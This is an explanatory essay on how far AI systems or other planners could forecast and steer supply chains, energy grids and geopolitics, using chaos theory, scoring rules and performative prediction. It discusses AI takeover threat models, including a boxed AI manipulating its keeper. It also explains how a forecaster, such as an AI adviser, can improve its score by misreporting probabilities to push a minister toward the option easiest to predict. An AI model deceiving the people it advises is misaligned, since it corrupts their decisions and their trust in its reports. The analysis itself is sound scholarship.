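# Can AI systems reliably model and steer complex societies? Prediction and control in supply chains, energy grids and geopolitics

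## What it would take to model and steer a society

Governments, central banks and large companies try to predict how a society or an economy will behave, and to steer it in a direction they prefer. A planner here means any single decision-maker that tries to do this, whether a state, a company or an AI system. How well could a planner do it, given enough data and computing power? The question has become more pressing because some accounts of catastrophic AI risk assume that an AI system with far better foresight than any human institution could direct an economy or a state, and could gain control over people largely through that foresight.

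Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes one version of the claim in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He imagines a system equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". One way he thinks a government might use it to seize power is as a "virtual Bismarck", named after the statesman who united Germany by diplomacy and war. This adviser would make diplomacy, military strategy and economic policy substantially more effective. Amodei finds it hard to see how countries without comparable AI could defend themselves.

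The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, accept that AI will surpass people in engineering, hacking and much of science, but doubt that this advantage carries over to long-range strategy. They argue that a society consists of many people who are each hard to predict and who react to one another, so far enough into the future a simple rule of thumb does as well as the most sophisticated forecast. As evidence they cite army entrance tests taken by Swedish men, on which doctors averaged 7.4, heads of large firms 6.7 and mayors 6.2. This is weak support, because the scores show who ends up in these jobs, not what a cleverer mayor would achieve. Researchers at AI Impacts also noted in *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) that a trade-off between intelligence and charisma would produce the same pattern.

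The same researchers explain why estimates of catastrophic risk depend on "headroom", their word for the gap between human skill and the best possible skill at a task. People with ordinary AI tools might be able to compete with a hostile system if strategy has little headroom, but they would start at a serious disadvantage if it has a lot. AI Impacts leans towards thinking it has a lot, since people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable.

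The claim requires steering as well as foresight. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would kill everyone, divide intelligence into predicting the world and steering it. Their online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, points out that predictions can be checked against reality, so good predictors with the same information converge on similar answers. No similar check determines which goal to pursue, so two equally skilled generals can steer towards opposite ends. They also hold that the two abilities mix in practice, because a good predictor has to plan experiments. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of the book in the magazine Reason, replies that a weather model able to run experiments would become more accurate without thereby controlling the weather. On this view,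 steering also needs "feedback, memory, actuators, and persistent goals", where an actuator is any part that acts on the world. The review also claims that language models cannot act, which is out of date because companies now run them as agents, but its point about what steering needs still holds.

### Three kinds of forecast

Suppose, as an invented example, that the dockworkers' contract at a large container port is about to expire. A forecast is a probability, or a range with probabilities, for a future event or quantity, such as a 36 per cent chance that the dockworkers will strike. A conditional forecast is a forecast of one event given that another occurs, such as an 80 per cent chance that an inland car plant will run short of parts if the dockworkers strike. A causal forecast is an estimate of what would change if someone took a particular action and everything else started out the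 same, such as a higher wage offer cutting the chance of a strike from 45 to 30 per cent.

A planner who mistakes a conditional forecast for a causal one can do the opposite of what would help. Suppose the records cover 200 earlier negotiations, half tense and half calm, and employers mostly raised their offer when they expected trouble.

| Negotiations | Offer raised | Offer not raised |
|---|---|---|
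| Tense | 40 strikes in 80 (50%) | 14 strikes in 20 (70%) |
| Calm | 2 strikes in 20 (10%) | 16 strikes in 80 (20%) |
| All | 42 strikes in 100 (42%) | 30 strikes in 100 (30%) |

Strikes followed 42 per cent of the raised offers and 30 per cent of the others. An outsider who hears that the employer has raised its offer is therefore right to think a strike more likely. But it would be wrong to advise the employer against raising it, because raised offers went with fewer strikes in both tense and calm talks. If tension was the only thing that influenced both the employers' offers and the dockworkers' decisions to strike, then always raising the offer would give a strike rate of 30 per cent (the average of 50 and 10), and never raising it would give 45 per cent. An analyst can work out this effect from the data only by knowing that tension matters and having a record of it.

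*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) defines a conditional forecast as a set containing one forecast of the outcome for each value the conditioning variable can take. For example, the UN's climate panel projects global temperature under several air pollution scenarios. When the conditioning variable is an action, this gives planners what they want, which is a forecast for each option. The paper calls a conditional forecast "observationally correct" if it is right for the values that can actually occur, and "counterfactually correct" if it is right for the values that cannot. But once a planner has settled on one option, no later event can show whether the forecasts for the other options were any good.

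Because the real world provides only one timeline, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) used simulated worlds in *ForecastBench-Sim*. They run a simulation up to a certain moment, describe its state in a written report, and ask AI models about its future. Then they replay the world from that moment, typically 1,000 times with different random numbers, and count how often each event occurs. For what they call a natural conditional, they reveal one true fact about what happens after that moment. The right answer is how often the outcome occurs in the replays where that fact holds. For an interventional conditional, they change something in the simulation. For example, in an epidemic among 5,000 simulated people, they vaccinate 25, 50 or 90 per cent of the population on day 21 and compare replays with and without the vaccine. This gives a true answer to a causal question, which history almost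 never does, though only for the simulator's own world.

### Fixed plans and feedback

Steering means acting on a system so that it reaches a chosen outcome and stays near it. One way is to plan every action in advance. To set a house's boiler hours correctly a week ahead, for example, a planner would need to know the week's weather, how much heat the walls lose, how many people will be home and whether any of them will open a window.

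A thermostat needs none of this. It measures the temperature, switches the boiler on when the room is colder than the target and off when it is warmer, and then measures again. If someone opens a window and the room gets too cold, the thermostat responds to the drop in temperature, whatever caused it. This is called feedback control, which means observing the result of each action and correcting for it instead of following a plan fixed in advance.

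Feedback needs less foresight, but measurement must be quick compared with the speed at which things go wrong. If a thermometer lagged by an hour, the boiler would keep heating a room that was already warm, then stay off while it grew cold, and the temperature would swing around the target. The action must also be strong enough. A small heater cannot keep a draughty hall at 20 degrees in January, however often its thermostat takes a reading. Feedback still requires some causal knowledge, because whoever installs the thermostat has to know that the boiler warms the room and roughly how fast.

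AI Impacts gives two examples of influencing a system without predicting it far ahead. Nobody can predict the weather in detail more than about ten days out, but people can influence it a little, for instance by seeding clouds, if they adjust what they do every day. No pinball player, human or machine, can plan a shot through more than a few bounces, but a machine could still beat a person by reacting faster or by hitting the ball so that it avoids the most unpredictable parts of the table.

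The employer at the port also gets some feedback, since it can make an offer, listen to the response and improve the offer. But the dockworkers may take weeks to vote, their union can bluff, and once the port has closed, a better offer does not bring back the lost days. A planner who learns of mistakes late, or cannot undo the first one, has to rely on foresight.

In one takeover story that AI Impacts recounts, an AI confined to a box says something to its keeper, who then uses a slightly different tone of voice with the next person. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends in everyone's death. The story is an extreme example of a fixed plan, and a single unpredictable link would break it. An AI that watched events and corrected its plan as it went could manage with much less foresight, but it would need a steady supply of accurate measurements, the means to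 move people and things, and enough time before anyone stopped it.

### How to score a forecast

A single outcome rarely proves a probability right or wrong, so researchers score forecasts over many questions. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster who knows nothing and always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a running test of AI forecasts on real events, gives this score as a reference point. Its public leaderboard now uses an easier-to-read scale called the Brier Index, where 100 per cent is perfect and 50 per cent is an uninformed guess, according to Epoch AI.

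The squaring keeps forecasters honest. Yudkowsky and Soares show in their supplement how a more obvious rule fails. Suppose that a forecaster earns whatever probability it placed on the answer that turned out true, and that it thinks one answer 80 per cent likely. Honest reporting earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average. Claiming certainty earns 0.80, so the rule rewards bluffing. Under the Brier score, if an event has true probability p and the forecaster states f, the average cost is

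p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term on the right is zero only when f equals p, so the forecaster does best by stating the true probability. The second term does not depend on the forecast. For an event with a true chance of 0.7 it is 0.21, and only better information about the event can reduce it. In simulated worlds, Lee and colleagues can find p by replaying the simulation, so they can drop the second term and score a model on the first alone.

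Researchers disagree about how much of the error in forecasting world politics cannot be eliminated. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who see AI as a "normal technology", predict that AI will not meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, because people are already close to the minimum possible error. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, agrees that a minimum exists but sees no reason to put it at the human level. It notes that anyone estimating the limit in 1980 would have set it at the level of professional pundits, and that superforecasters (people with some of the best records in forecasting tournaments) have since done better.

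A low Brier score depends partly on calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Of all the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance, about 70 per cent happen. Similarly, if a calibrated forecaster says that a quantity has a 75 per cent chance of staying below some level, it should exceed that level about a quarter of the time. Lee and colleagues asked 24 AI models, on their lowest reasoning settings, for such forecasts about a strategy game 150 turns ahead. The outcomes exceeded the models' 75 per cent levels 56 per cent of the time on average, because the models had badly underestimated how much the simulated civilisations would grow.

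Calibration alone is easy to achieve, however. The base rate of an event is how often events of its kind have happened in comparable cases. For the port, it is 72 strikes in 200 negotiations, or 36 per cent. A forecaster who says "36 per cent" before every negotiation will be well calibrated as long as conditions hold, but will never tell a tense negotiation from a calm one. Even so, forecasting the base rate beat all 24 models on events in the strategy game that were neither very likely nor very unlikely, although 17 of the models beat it in a city simulator.

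The conditions in which a model is used can differ from those it learned from, a problem called distribution shift. Narayanan and Kapoor, in a passage that the AI Futures Project quotes, cite a commercial sepsis-prediction tool that looked accurate in its maker's own validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

### What "reliable" could mean

A good average score can be the wrong test of a forecasting system for a planner who fears disasters, though it is what people usually mean by "reliable". If an event has a true chance of 1 in 100, a forecaster who always says "never" has an average Brier score of 0.0100, and one who states the exact probability scores 0.0099. The scores are almost the same, even though the first forecaster never warns of a disaster. A logarithmic score separates the two sharply because its penalty is infinite when an event that was called impossible occurs.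 Lee and colleagues use a score of this type for events with a true chance of 5 per cent or less. In the city simulator, all 24 models overestimated the chance of such events, with average forecasts from 5 to 30 per cent against a true average of 1.5 per cent. The more capable models overestimated by less.

Reliability can also mean success at reaching a goal, and forecasting scores are a poor guide to that. A thermostat can hold a room at 20 degrees for years without making any forecasts. An employer might know the exact odds of a strike and still have no offer that the dockworkers would accept. It is also harder to tell what caused a success. If the port stays open, the employer's strategy may not be the reason, because 64 per cent of the earlier negotiations also ended without a strike. Only a causal forecast or an experiment can show what the strategy added.

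How much each of these abilities matters depends on the system. Engineers know the physical laws of a power grid and can measure its state many times a second, and apart from the occasional saboteur, nobody is trying to defeat them. A supply chain depends on contracts and habits as much as on physics, and many firms hold its data privately, competing as well as cooperating with each other. Geopolitics has no comparable known laws, leaders hide their intentions, and opponents study the planner's moves to thwart them.

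## How chaos and chance limit prediction

Some systems resist long-range prediction even though physicists know every law that governs them. In a chaotic system, two starting states that are almost identical lead to very different outcomes, a property called sensitive dependence on initial conditions. A forecaster never knows the starting state exactly, so every forecast begins with a small error. While the error is still small, it grows exponentially on average:

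error(t) = initial error × exp(λt).

The rate λ (lambda) is the Lyapunov exponent, and 1/λ is the Lyapunov time, in which the error grows by a factor of about 2.7. Suppose that a forecaster can tolerate errors up to a certain size. The forecast stops being useful at the time T when the error reaches that size, so the tolerated error equals the initial error × exp(λT). Dividing both sides by the initial error and taking logarithms gives

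T = (1/λ) ln(tolerated error / initial error).

In a chaotic system, better measurement extends the forecast horizon only slightly, because the horizon grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the tolerated error and the initial error. If the tolerated error is 1,000 times the initial error, a forecaster who wants to see twice as far ahead with the same tolerance has to make the initial error 1,000 times smaller.

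In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, written for AI Impacts, Heninger (2023) describes a ball moving without friction between three round discs, each with a radius R of 2 cm and separated by gaps L of 5 cm. Two possible paths that approach a disc side by side, a tiny distance d apart, meet its curved surface at angles that differ by at least d/R. The bounce doubles this difference, so the paths are at least 2Ld/R apart when the ball reaches the next disc. With these measurements 2L/R is 5, so an error in the ball's position grows at least fivefold with every collision.

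If time is counted in collisions, λ is the natural logarithm of 5, or about 1.61, and the formula gives these limits:

| Initial error | Collisions before the error reaches 1 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.4 |
| 1 micrometre | 5.7 |
| 1 nanometre | 10.0 |
| 1 picometre | 14.3 |

Each 1,000-fold improvement in measurement precision lets a forecaster predict only about four more collisions. Heninger starts with an error the width of an atom, a tenth of a nanometre, and finds that it exceeds the radius of a disc after 12 collisions. For a steel ball of about 80 grams, Heisenberg's uncertainty principle starts to matter only at around 10⁻¹⁷ metres, so Heninger is too strict when he argues that the principle rules out greater than atomic precision and therefore limits any intelligence to 12 collisions. Even so, the ten-million-fold gain in precision would add only ten collisions.

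The weather may be even harder to predict than the formula implies, because in the formula a smaller initial error always extends the forecast. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 for a fixed limit on how far ahead the weather can be predicted. Storms contain clouds and clouds contain eddies, and errors grow faster at smaller scales. Suppose that a weather model is useful for seven days and a bigger computer lets it represent details half the size. If errors in those details grow twice as fast, the gain is only 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75 days, and the total never exceeds 7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 14 days. When Palmer wrote, nobody had proved that the equations of fluid motion impose such a limit.

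Machine learning can forecast simpler chaotic systems surprisingly far ahead. Gilpin (2023) compared 24 forecasting methods on 135 chaotic systems with few variables. Large general-purpose models did best, predicting accurately for up to two dozen Lyapunov times. Over that period, an initial error grows by a factor of about 26 billion, so such forecasts need data as clean as those from a computer simulation.

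### Does chaos put a ceiling on intelligence?

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) considers a superintelligence with unlimited computing power and memory that still has to obey the laws of physics. To plan, it must predict the results of its actions, but its instruments have finite precision, outside forces disturb whatever it is studying, and heat and quantum effects add more errors. It could remove some of this uncertainty, but the time over which it could predict would grow only with the logarithm of the improvement. Heninger and Johnson conclude that there is a low limit to how good any system can get at some skills, however intelligent it is. They think this may apply to manipulating people, because a superintelligence that could not predict how someone would respond would find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over them.

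Critics of this argument object that people live in the same chaotic world, yet run companies and have travelled to the Moon. If chaos ruled out effective planning, it would rule it out for humans too. Heninger answers that people succeed by avoiding chaos. Professional pinball players, for example, catch the ball on a flipper, then aim for a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to them.

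Heninger claims that a pinball player who cannot predict the ball cannot plan a strategy that works consistently, but professionals have one, which weakens his case. The limit on predicting bounces is little guide to how high a score is possible. Similarly, a government that cannot forecast a hurricane a month ahead can still stop subsidising houses on an exposed coast. Chaos defeats a plan that depends on a particular outcome of a chaotic process, as in the story of the boxed AI and its keeper, but not a plan that works whatever the outcome. How far an AI could outdo people would depend on how much predictable structure they have overlooked, and we cannot learn that from chaos theory.

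Another reply is that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable when individual events are not. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next year, but climate records give a good estimate of the probability. Heninger and Johnson accept this for relatively simple chaotic systems, and planners often need only probabilities. Palmer describes how weather forecasters run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states. The more the forecasts spread out, the less predictable the atmosphere is at that time. Relief agencies used to wait for a disaster before sending help, but some now send food, medicine and shelter when the forecast probability of a disaster exceeds a threshold chosen in advance.

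Heninger and Johnson point out that past frequencies are a poor guide when a system's statistics change unpredictably, or when the system can settle into several quite different patterns depending on how it starts. Societies may well have this problem. For example, a country's long record of peaceful elections is little help in predicting what will happen after a coup.

### Steering a chaotic system

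Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990) showed in *Controlling Chaos* that the sensitivity that lets tiny disturbances have large effects also makes it possible to steer a chaotic system with tiny adjustments. A chaotic system never settles down, but it keeps passing close to cycles that it would repeat forever if nothing disturbed it. These cycles are unstable, so even a slight disturbance drives the system away from them. The controller first records the system's behaviour to find some of these cycles and learn how the system moves near them. It chooses the cycle that gives the best performance and waits until the system comes close. It then makes a small change to one setting, calculated so that the system's next pass falls on a path leading into the cycle, and corrects again whenever the system begins to drift away.

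The controller can learn what it needs from measurements, without knowing the system's equations. Experimenters used the method to control a physical system later the same year. But the method can only stabilise cycles that the system already contains, so it cannot produce every outcome a planner might want. Gentler pushes also take longer to work. In Ott and colleagues' numerical example, halving the largest permitted push slightly more than doubles the average time before control takes hold. Random noise can knock the system out of its cycle, after which it wanders until it next comes close, and the method is useless if this happens often.

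AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) gives two conditions for controlling a chaotic system. The controller must be able to act on the same things that disturb the system, and must do so faster than the Lyapunov time, before small deviations grow large. In groups of neurons that behave chaotically, this time is typically less than a second. Complete control of a brain would therefore require precise inputs at points inside it more than once a second. This makes it very unlikely that anyone could dictate a person's every thought from outside, but employers and advertisers can influence people without that level of control.

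A recent simulation shows how control by small pushes might work on a larger scale. In *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025) tried to weaken a simulated storm over 72 hours. Every hour, their controller estimated the storm's state from imperfect measurements and ran 100 slightly different forecasts of the next hour. It compared the forecasts to work out where removing moisture near the sea surface would weaken the storm, then removed it there. This is feedback control, and it never needed a forecast longer than one hour.

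The researchers tried six settings, each restricting the changes to a smaller area than the last. The storm weakened in all but the most restricted one. The area treated at any one time could be under 1,000 square kilometres, whereas an earlier study of ocean cooling had required around 100,000. However, the controller had to cut evaporation by an estimated 25 to 50 per cent in the places it treated, and nobody has shown how to do that at sea. The controller also had two advantages no real planner has. Its forecasts came from the same weather model that generated the storm, and it received accurate readings of wind, temperature and humidity every 10 kilometres.

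### Are societies chaotic?

Chaos in the strict sense arises from a system's own rules, even without randomness. But a society might be unpredictable because random shocks keep hitting it from outside, or because governments and researchers have poor data about it.

These explanations have different consequences for a planner. In a chaotic system, a more precise measurement today extends the forecast a little, and a small push can have a large effect. In a noisy system, many of the important shocks have not happened yet, so no measurement of today's conditions can reveal them. Errors may also grow more slowly. If a price moves up or down at random each day, the typical forecasting error grows with the square root of time, so it is only ten times as large after 100 days as after one, and the effect of a small push to the price does not grow. If forecasts fail because the data are poor, better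 sensors and records could fix much of the problem.

There is little evidence of strict chaos in societies. AI Impacts considers traffic the clearest case, because engineers can model it as a fluid and its flow can vary chaotically. Financial markets are a more doubtful case, because traders look for patterns, and if one found a chaotic pattern and made money from it, the pattern would probably disappear.

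Statistical tests have not settled whether economic systems are chaotic. The usual evidence for chaos is a positive Lyapunov exponent, but *A unified theory of chaos linking nonlinear dynamics and statistical physics* (2010) argues that a positive exponent is neither necessary nor sufficient. It calls detecting chaos in complex data an open problem in economics, physics and biology. *Estimating the predictability of economic and financial time series* (2012) cites a study by Kyrtsou and Serletis of the daily exchange rate between the US and Canadian dollars. They found a negative exponent, which counts against chaos by the usual test, and remarked that random shocks make noisy chaos impossible to tell apart from pure randomness.

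AI Impacts finds it plausible that societies contain both chaotic and non-chaotic processes and can switch between them. If so, no single λ fits the formula, and we cannot use chaos theory to calculate how many months or years ahead a planner could predict. Any estimate has to come from attempts to predict real social outcomes.

### How much error is irreducible?

Irreducible error is the error that no forecaster can eliminate with a given set of information. It depends on the information as well as on the event. Someone who calls a coin toss in advance cannot do better than 50 per cent, but high-speed footage of the spinning coin might allow a better forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about geopolitical forecasting is a claim about irreducible error. Such a claim is hard to test because a bad forecast can result from a weak model or missing data as well as from chance.

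Two studies from before today's language models tried to separate these causes. Both measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts account for. Perfect forecasts have an R² of 1, and forecasting the average every time gives 0.

*Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) treats success as the sum of skill, meaning every stable quality that helps a person or product succeed, and luck, meaning everything else. A forecaster who knew the skill exactly and understood its effect still couldn't predict luck, so the highest possible R² is 1 minus luck's share of the variation in success.

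Researchers tried to predict how often Twitter users would repost a link, using only information available before each post. The data covered 852 million tweets by 51 million users in February 2015. They trained their models on the first three weeks and tested them on the last week. Information about the content, such as its topic and how well the same link had done before, gave an R² below 0.05. Adding basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, raised it to nearly 0.2. Adding the user's past success raised it to 0.42, or to 0.48 for the 183 million tweets with complete information. A model using only past success did almost as well as one using all the information.

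Martin and colleagues took this plateau as a sign that much of the remaining variation was luck, though they acknowledged that new data or better models might still improve the result. They also explored the limit in theory by simulating posts spreading through a network of seven million users. In the simulation, a forecaster who knew the network and each post's appeal perfectly could do much better than 0.48. But even small errors in judging appeal, or slight differences in appeal between posts, lowered the limit substantially.

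The study deliberately excluded forecasts made after a post had started to spread, which are usually much more accurate. Its results are therefore relevant to designing a successful post in advance, but they understate what a planner could do by watching the first few hours and then responding.

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of predictions about individual lives, the 2017 Fragile Families Challenge. The data came from a study of children born in large US cities around 2000. Researchers had interviewed the families repeatedly, visited their homes and tested the children. Participants in the Challenge received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age nine. For half of the families, they also received six outcomes at age 15, including school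 grades, eviction and whether the child's main carer had lost a job. They had to predict the same outcomes for the other half.

The best of the 160 teams reached an R² of about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model did only slightly worse and beat many of the teams. It used four variables, three about the mother and one measuring the outcome, or a close proxy, at age nine. The teams used a wide range of methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than the best prediction was to the truth. The teams also tended to fail on the same families, especially those with unusual outcomes, such as very high or low grades.

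This agreement suggests that the choice of method was not the main problem, but the lives may still have been predictable with more or better data. The organisers had removed genetic and geographic information for privacy, the outcomes were self-reported, and a few thousand families may be too few for a model to learn subtle patterns from thousands of variables.

Both studies therefore show what the methods of their time could achieve, but they don't establish how much a current AI system could learn from the same records. Lee and colleagues could measure avoidable error directly because they could replay their simulated worlds, but nobody can replay a real family's life or a real country's history.

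A planner may care more about totals than about individuals. Suppose each of 10,000 households has a 5 per cent chance of eviction, independently of the others. Nobody could predict which households would lose their homes, but the total would be about 500, typically give or take 22. Martin and colleagues cite a similar contrast in earlier research on Twitter, where a model had an R² of about 0.34 for individual posts but 0.98 when predictions and outcomes were averaged. But averaging removes only the luck that affects each household separately. A recession or a new housing law affects all of them at once, so counting more households does not reduce the resulting error.

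## Why people's reactions and scattered knowledge make planning hard

People, unlike hurricanes, react to forecasts. A prediction is performative when people act on it and so change the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic et al., 2020) gives the example of a bank that judges a borrower likely to default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Planners face the same difficulty when they publish forecasts or visibly act on them.

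Suppose, as an invented example, that a government forecasts next month's rice shortage in thousands of tonnes. The shortage would be a if the government forecast none, and each tonne of forecast shortage leads households to hoard another b tonnes. If the forecast is F, then

shortage = a + bF.

Suppose a is 10 and b is 0.5. A forecaster who ignores hoarding predicts 10, but the shortage turns out to be 15. The forecaster predicts 15 for the next month, and the shortage is 17.5. The forecasts approach 20, the only forecast that is still correct after people hear it, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. If b is 1.5, each tonne of forecast shortage adds 1.5 tonnes of real shortage, and the shortage grows every month. But b can be negative if a forecast of shortage prompts importers to bring in extra rice. The table shows the shortage each month when the first forecast is 10 and every later forecast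 equals the previous month's shortage.

| Month | b = 0.5 | b = 1.5 | b = −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 47.5 | 10 |
| 3 | 18.8 | 81.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 19.4 | 131.9 | 10 |

When b is −1.5, a forecast of 4 is correct, because 10 − 1.5 × 4 = 4, but a forecaster who keeps repeating last month's figure never reaches it. The errors shrink toward zero only if b lies between −1 and 1, because each new forecast multiplies the distance from the correct one by b.

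Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Their forecaster retrains a model repeatedly, each time on data that people produced while responding to the previous version. If people react only mildly to changes in the model, retraining catches up with them. To state this exactly, let ε be the most that the data can shift when the model's settings change by one unit. Let γ measure how strongly the model's loss (its penalty for errors) curves upwards around its minimum, and let β be the fastest rate at which the slope of the loss can change as the settings or the data change. If

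ε < γ/β,

retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by εβ/γ or less. If ε is equal to γ/β or larger, retraining can fail to converge. With squared error in the rice example, γ equals β and ε is the size of b, so the condition again puts b between −1 and 1.

A forecaster who knew a and b could publish 20 immediately. But b is a causal effect, and it may change. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model always produces the same response, but households that have been through one panic may hoard sooner the next time. A correct forecast can also do harm. If the government publishes 20, the forecast is accurate but the country ends up 20,000 tonnes short. Publishing 0 would be wrong, but the shortage would be only 10,000 tonnes, at least until households stop believing the government.

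### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Boeken and colleagues give an example in which no forecast can be correct. In it, policymakers order social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a large Covid outbreak exceeds one half. The outbreak always happens without distancing and never happens with it. A forecast above one half therefore makes the true probability 0, and any other forecast makes it 1.

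The trap depends on the abrupt threshold. If policymakers acted with a probability equal to the forecast, F, the chance of an outbreak would be 1 − F. A forecast of one half would then be correct, though of little use.

Boeken and colleagues keep the forecast correct by making it conditional on the action, for example by predicting many cases without distancing and few with it. Both predictions stay true whatever policymakers decide after hearing them, because the forecast affects the outbreak only through that decision. The paper proves that if we know only which things influence which, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision.

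That condition is hard to meet. Suppose the government asks how large the rice shortage will be with rationing and without it. Households also hear the forecasts and may hoard rice in response, so the forecasts can still change the outcome. The forecaster would also have to make the forecasts depend on how much households hoard, which the government does not control.

A forecaster who knows the correct probabilities may score better by misreporting them. Suppose a minister wants some event to happen, and option A gives it a 50 per cent chance while option B gives it 25 per cent. If the forecaster reports this honestly, the minister chooses A and the forecaster's average Brier score is 0.25 (lower is better). If the forecaster claims that A offers only 20 per cent, the minister chooses B, and the forecaster's honest forecast of 25 per cent for B earns an average score of 0.19. Because the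 minister never tries A, the lie goes undetected. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot prevent this in general. An AI adviser trained only for accuracy would have the same incentive to push its client towards whichever option is easiest to predict.

Exaggerating can improve a forecaster's score, even with a single forecast. In a coin example from Perdomo and colleagues, with numbers chosen here, the chance of heads is 0.7 + 0.1 × (F − 0.5), where F is the forecast chance of heads. The correct forecast is about 0.722, which has an average Brier score of 0.2006 (lower is better). A forecast of 0.75 is too high, because the true chance is then 0.725, but it scores 0.2000 because it makes the coin slightly more predictable.

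As a remedy, Boeken and colleagues propose rewarding the forecaster mainly for how well things turn out for the decision-maker, with an accuracy bonus too small to affect which option is chosen. Setting the bonus requires knowing the smallest gap in value between any two options. They also propose penalising only the avoidable part of the error, (f − p)², where f is the forecast and p the true probability, so that forecasters gain no advantage from easy questions. This requires estimating p from repeated cases, so it is possible for a lender but not for a government facing its first pandemic in a century.

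### The Lucas critique and Goodhart's law

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised a common way of advising governments, which was to predict the effects of a new policy from equations fitted to past data. The Lucas critique is that a relation estimated under one policy can fail under another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes.

Suppose that unemployment follows this rule, in per cent:

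unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

In a hypothetical country, people have expected 2 per cent inflation for decades, and unemployment is usually 6 per cent. In years when inflation happens to reach 4 per cent, firms mistake rising prices for rising demand and hire more workers, so unemployment falls to 5 per cent. An adviser who sees only the inflation and unemployment records might recommend 4 per cent inflation every year. But people would come to expect it, and unemployment would return to 6 per cent while inflation stayed at 4 per cent.

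The port employer could make the same mistake. Judging by the earlier records, always raising the offer would cut the strike rate to 30 per cent. But once the union learned that the employer always gave way, it would have a reason to demand more, and the old strike rates would no longer apply. A more powerful model trained on the same records would not help, since they contain no negotiations under the new policy. Lucas wanted economists to model what people want and expect, and predict their responses from that. This can succeed only if the theory of people's behaviour is right.

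Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control. Goodhart's law is usually stated as the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In a simulation by Perdomo and colleagues, loan applicants who understand a lender's model change what they can, such as their number of open credit lines, to lower their predicted risk. Their real chance of default stays the same, so the lender's forecasts become too optimistic. The lender can retrain its model, but the applicants then adapt again. Whether this cycle settles down depends on how hard it is for applicants to change their details. Details they can't change, such as age, remain useful to the lender.

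### The economic calculation debate

Economists have argued for a century about whether a government could do a good job of deciding directly what everyone should produce. Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation* traces the dispute to Vienna after the First World War, when Otto Neurath argued that the war economy had shown that central planning was feasible. Ludwig von Mises replied in 1920 that planners could not compare costs. If the state owns every mine and machine, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices. A planner choosing between a steel bridge and a concrete one could count the tonnes of each material but could not tell what the country would give up by using them.

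Oskar Lange answered in 1936 that a planning board could set prices itself. Managers would treat these prices as given, and the board would raise them for goods in shortage and lower them for goods in surplus. This is feedback control, and it needs much less information than a complete plan.

Friedrich Hayek replied to Lange and others in 1945 that no central body could gather all the knowledge that efficient decisions require (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025, *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*). Much of this knowledge is local and short-lived, such as the knowledge that a lorry is leaving half empty tonight. Some of it is tacit, meaning that people use it but cannot easily put it into words, as when a mechanic hears that an engine is about to fail. Prices let people benefit from such knowledge without receiving it. In Hayek's example, retold by Acemoglu (2023), the price of tin rises when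 tin becomes scarcer, and users use less of it without needing to know why.

Hayek also thought that markets discover or even produce new information. For example, nobody knows how many people in a town will pay extra for sourdough until a bakery offers it. No survey could find this out beforehand, because the customers would not yet have had to choose. Lange's board could observe shortages of existing goods, but it would still need someone with a reason to try new ones.

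### How much computing would a planned economy need?

In the 1960s Lange wrote that a computer could now solve the economy's equations in less than a second. The method closest to what he had in mind is linear programming, which the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich had developed for industrial planning. A planner chooses a list of outputs, y, to

maximise v · y, subject to Cy ≤ x.

Here v lists how much each product is worth, x lists the available resources, and C records how much of each resource a unit of each product uses.

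Suppose a workshop has 120 metres of wool and 140 hours of labour. A coat takes 2 metres and 4 hours, and a blanket takes 3 metres and 1 hour. If a coat is worth 5 and a blanket 4, the best plan is to make 30 coats and 20 blankets, which uses all the wool and labour and is worth 230. The calculation also shows that another metre of wool would add 1.1 to the total value and another hour of labour would add 0.7. If v and C are correct, these "shadow prices" let the planner compare costs without a market, which Mises thought impossible.

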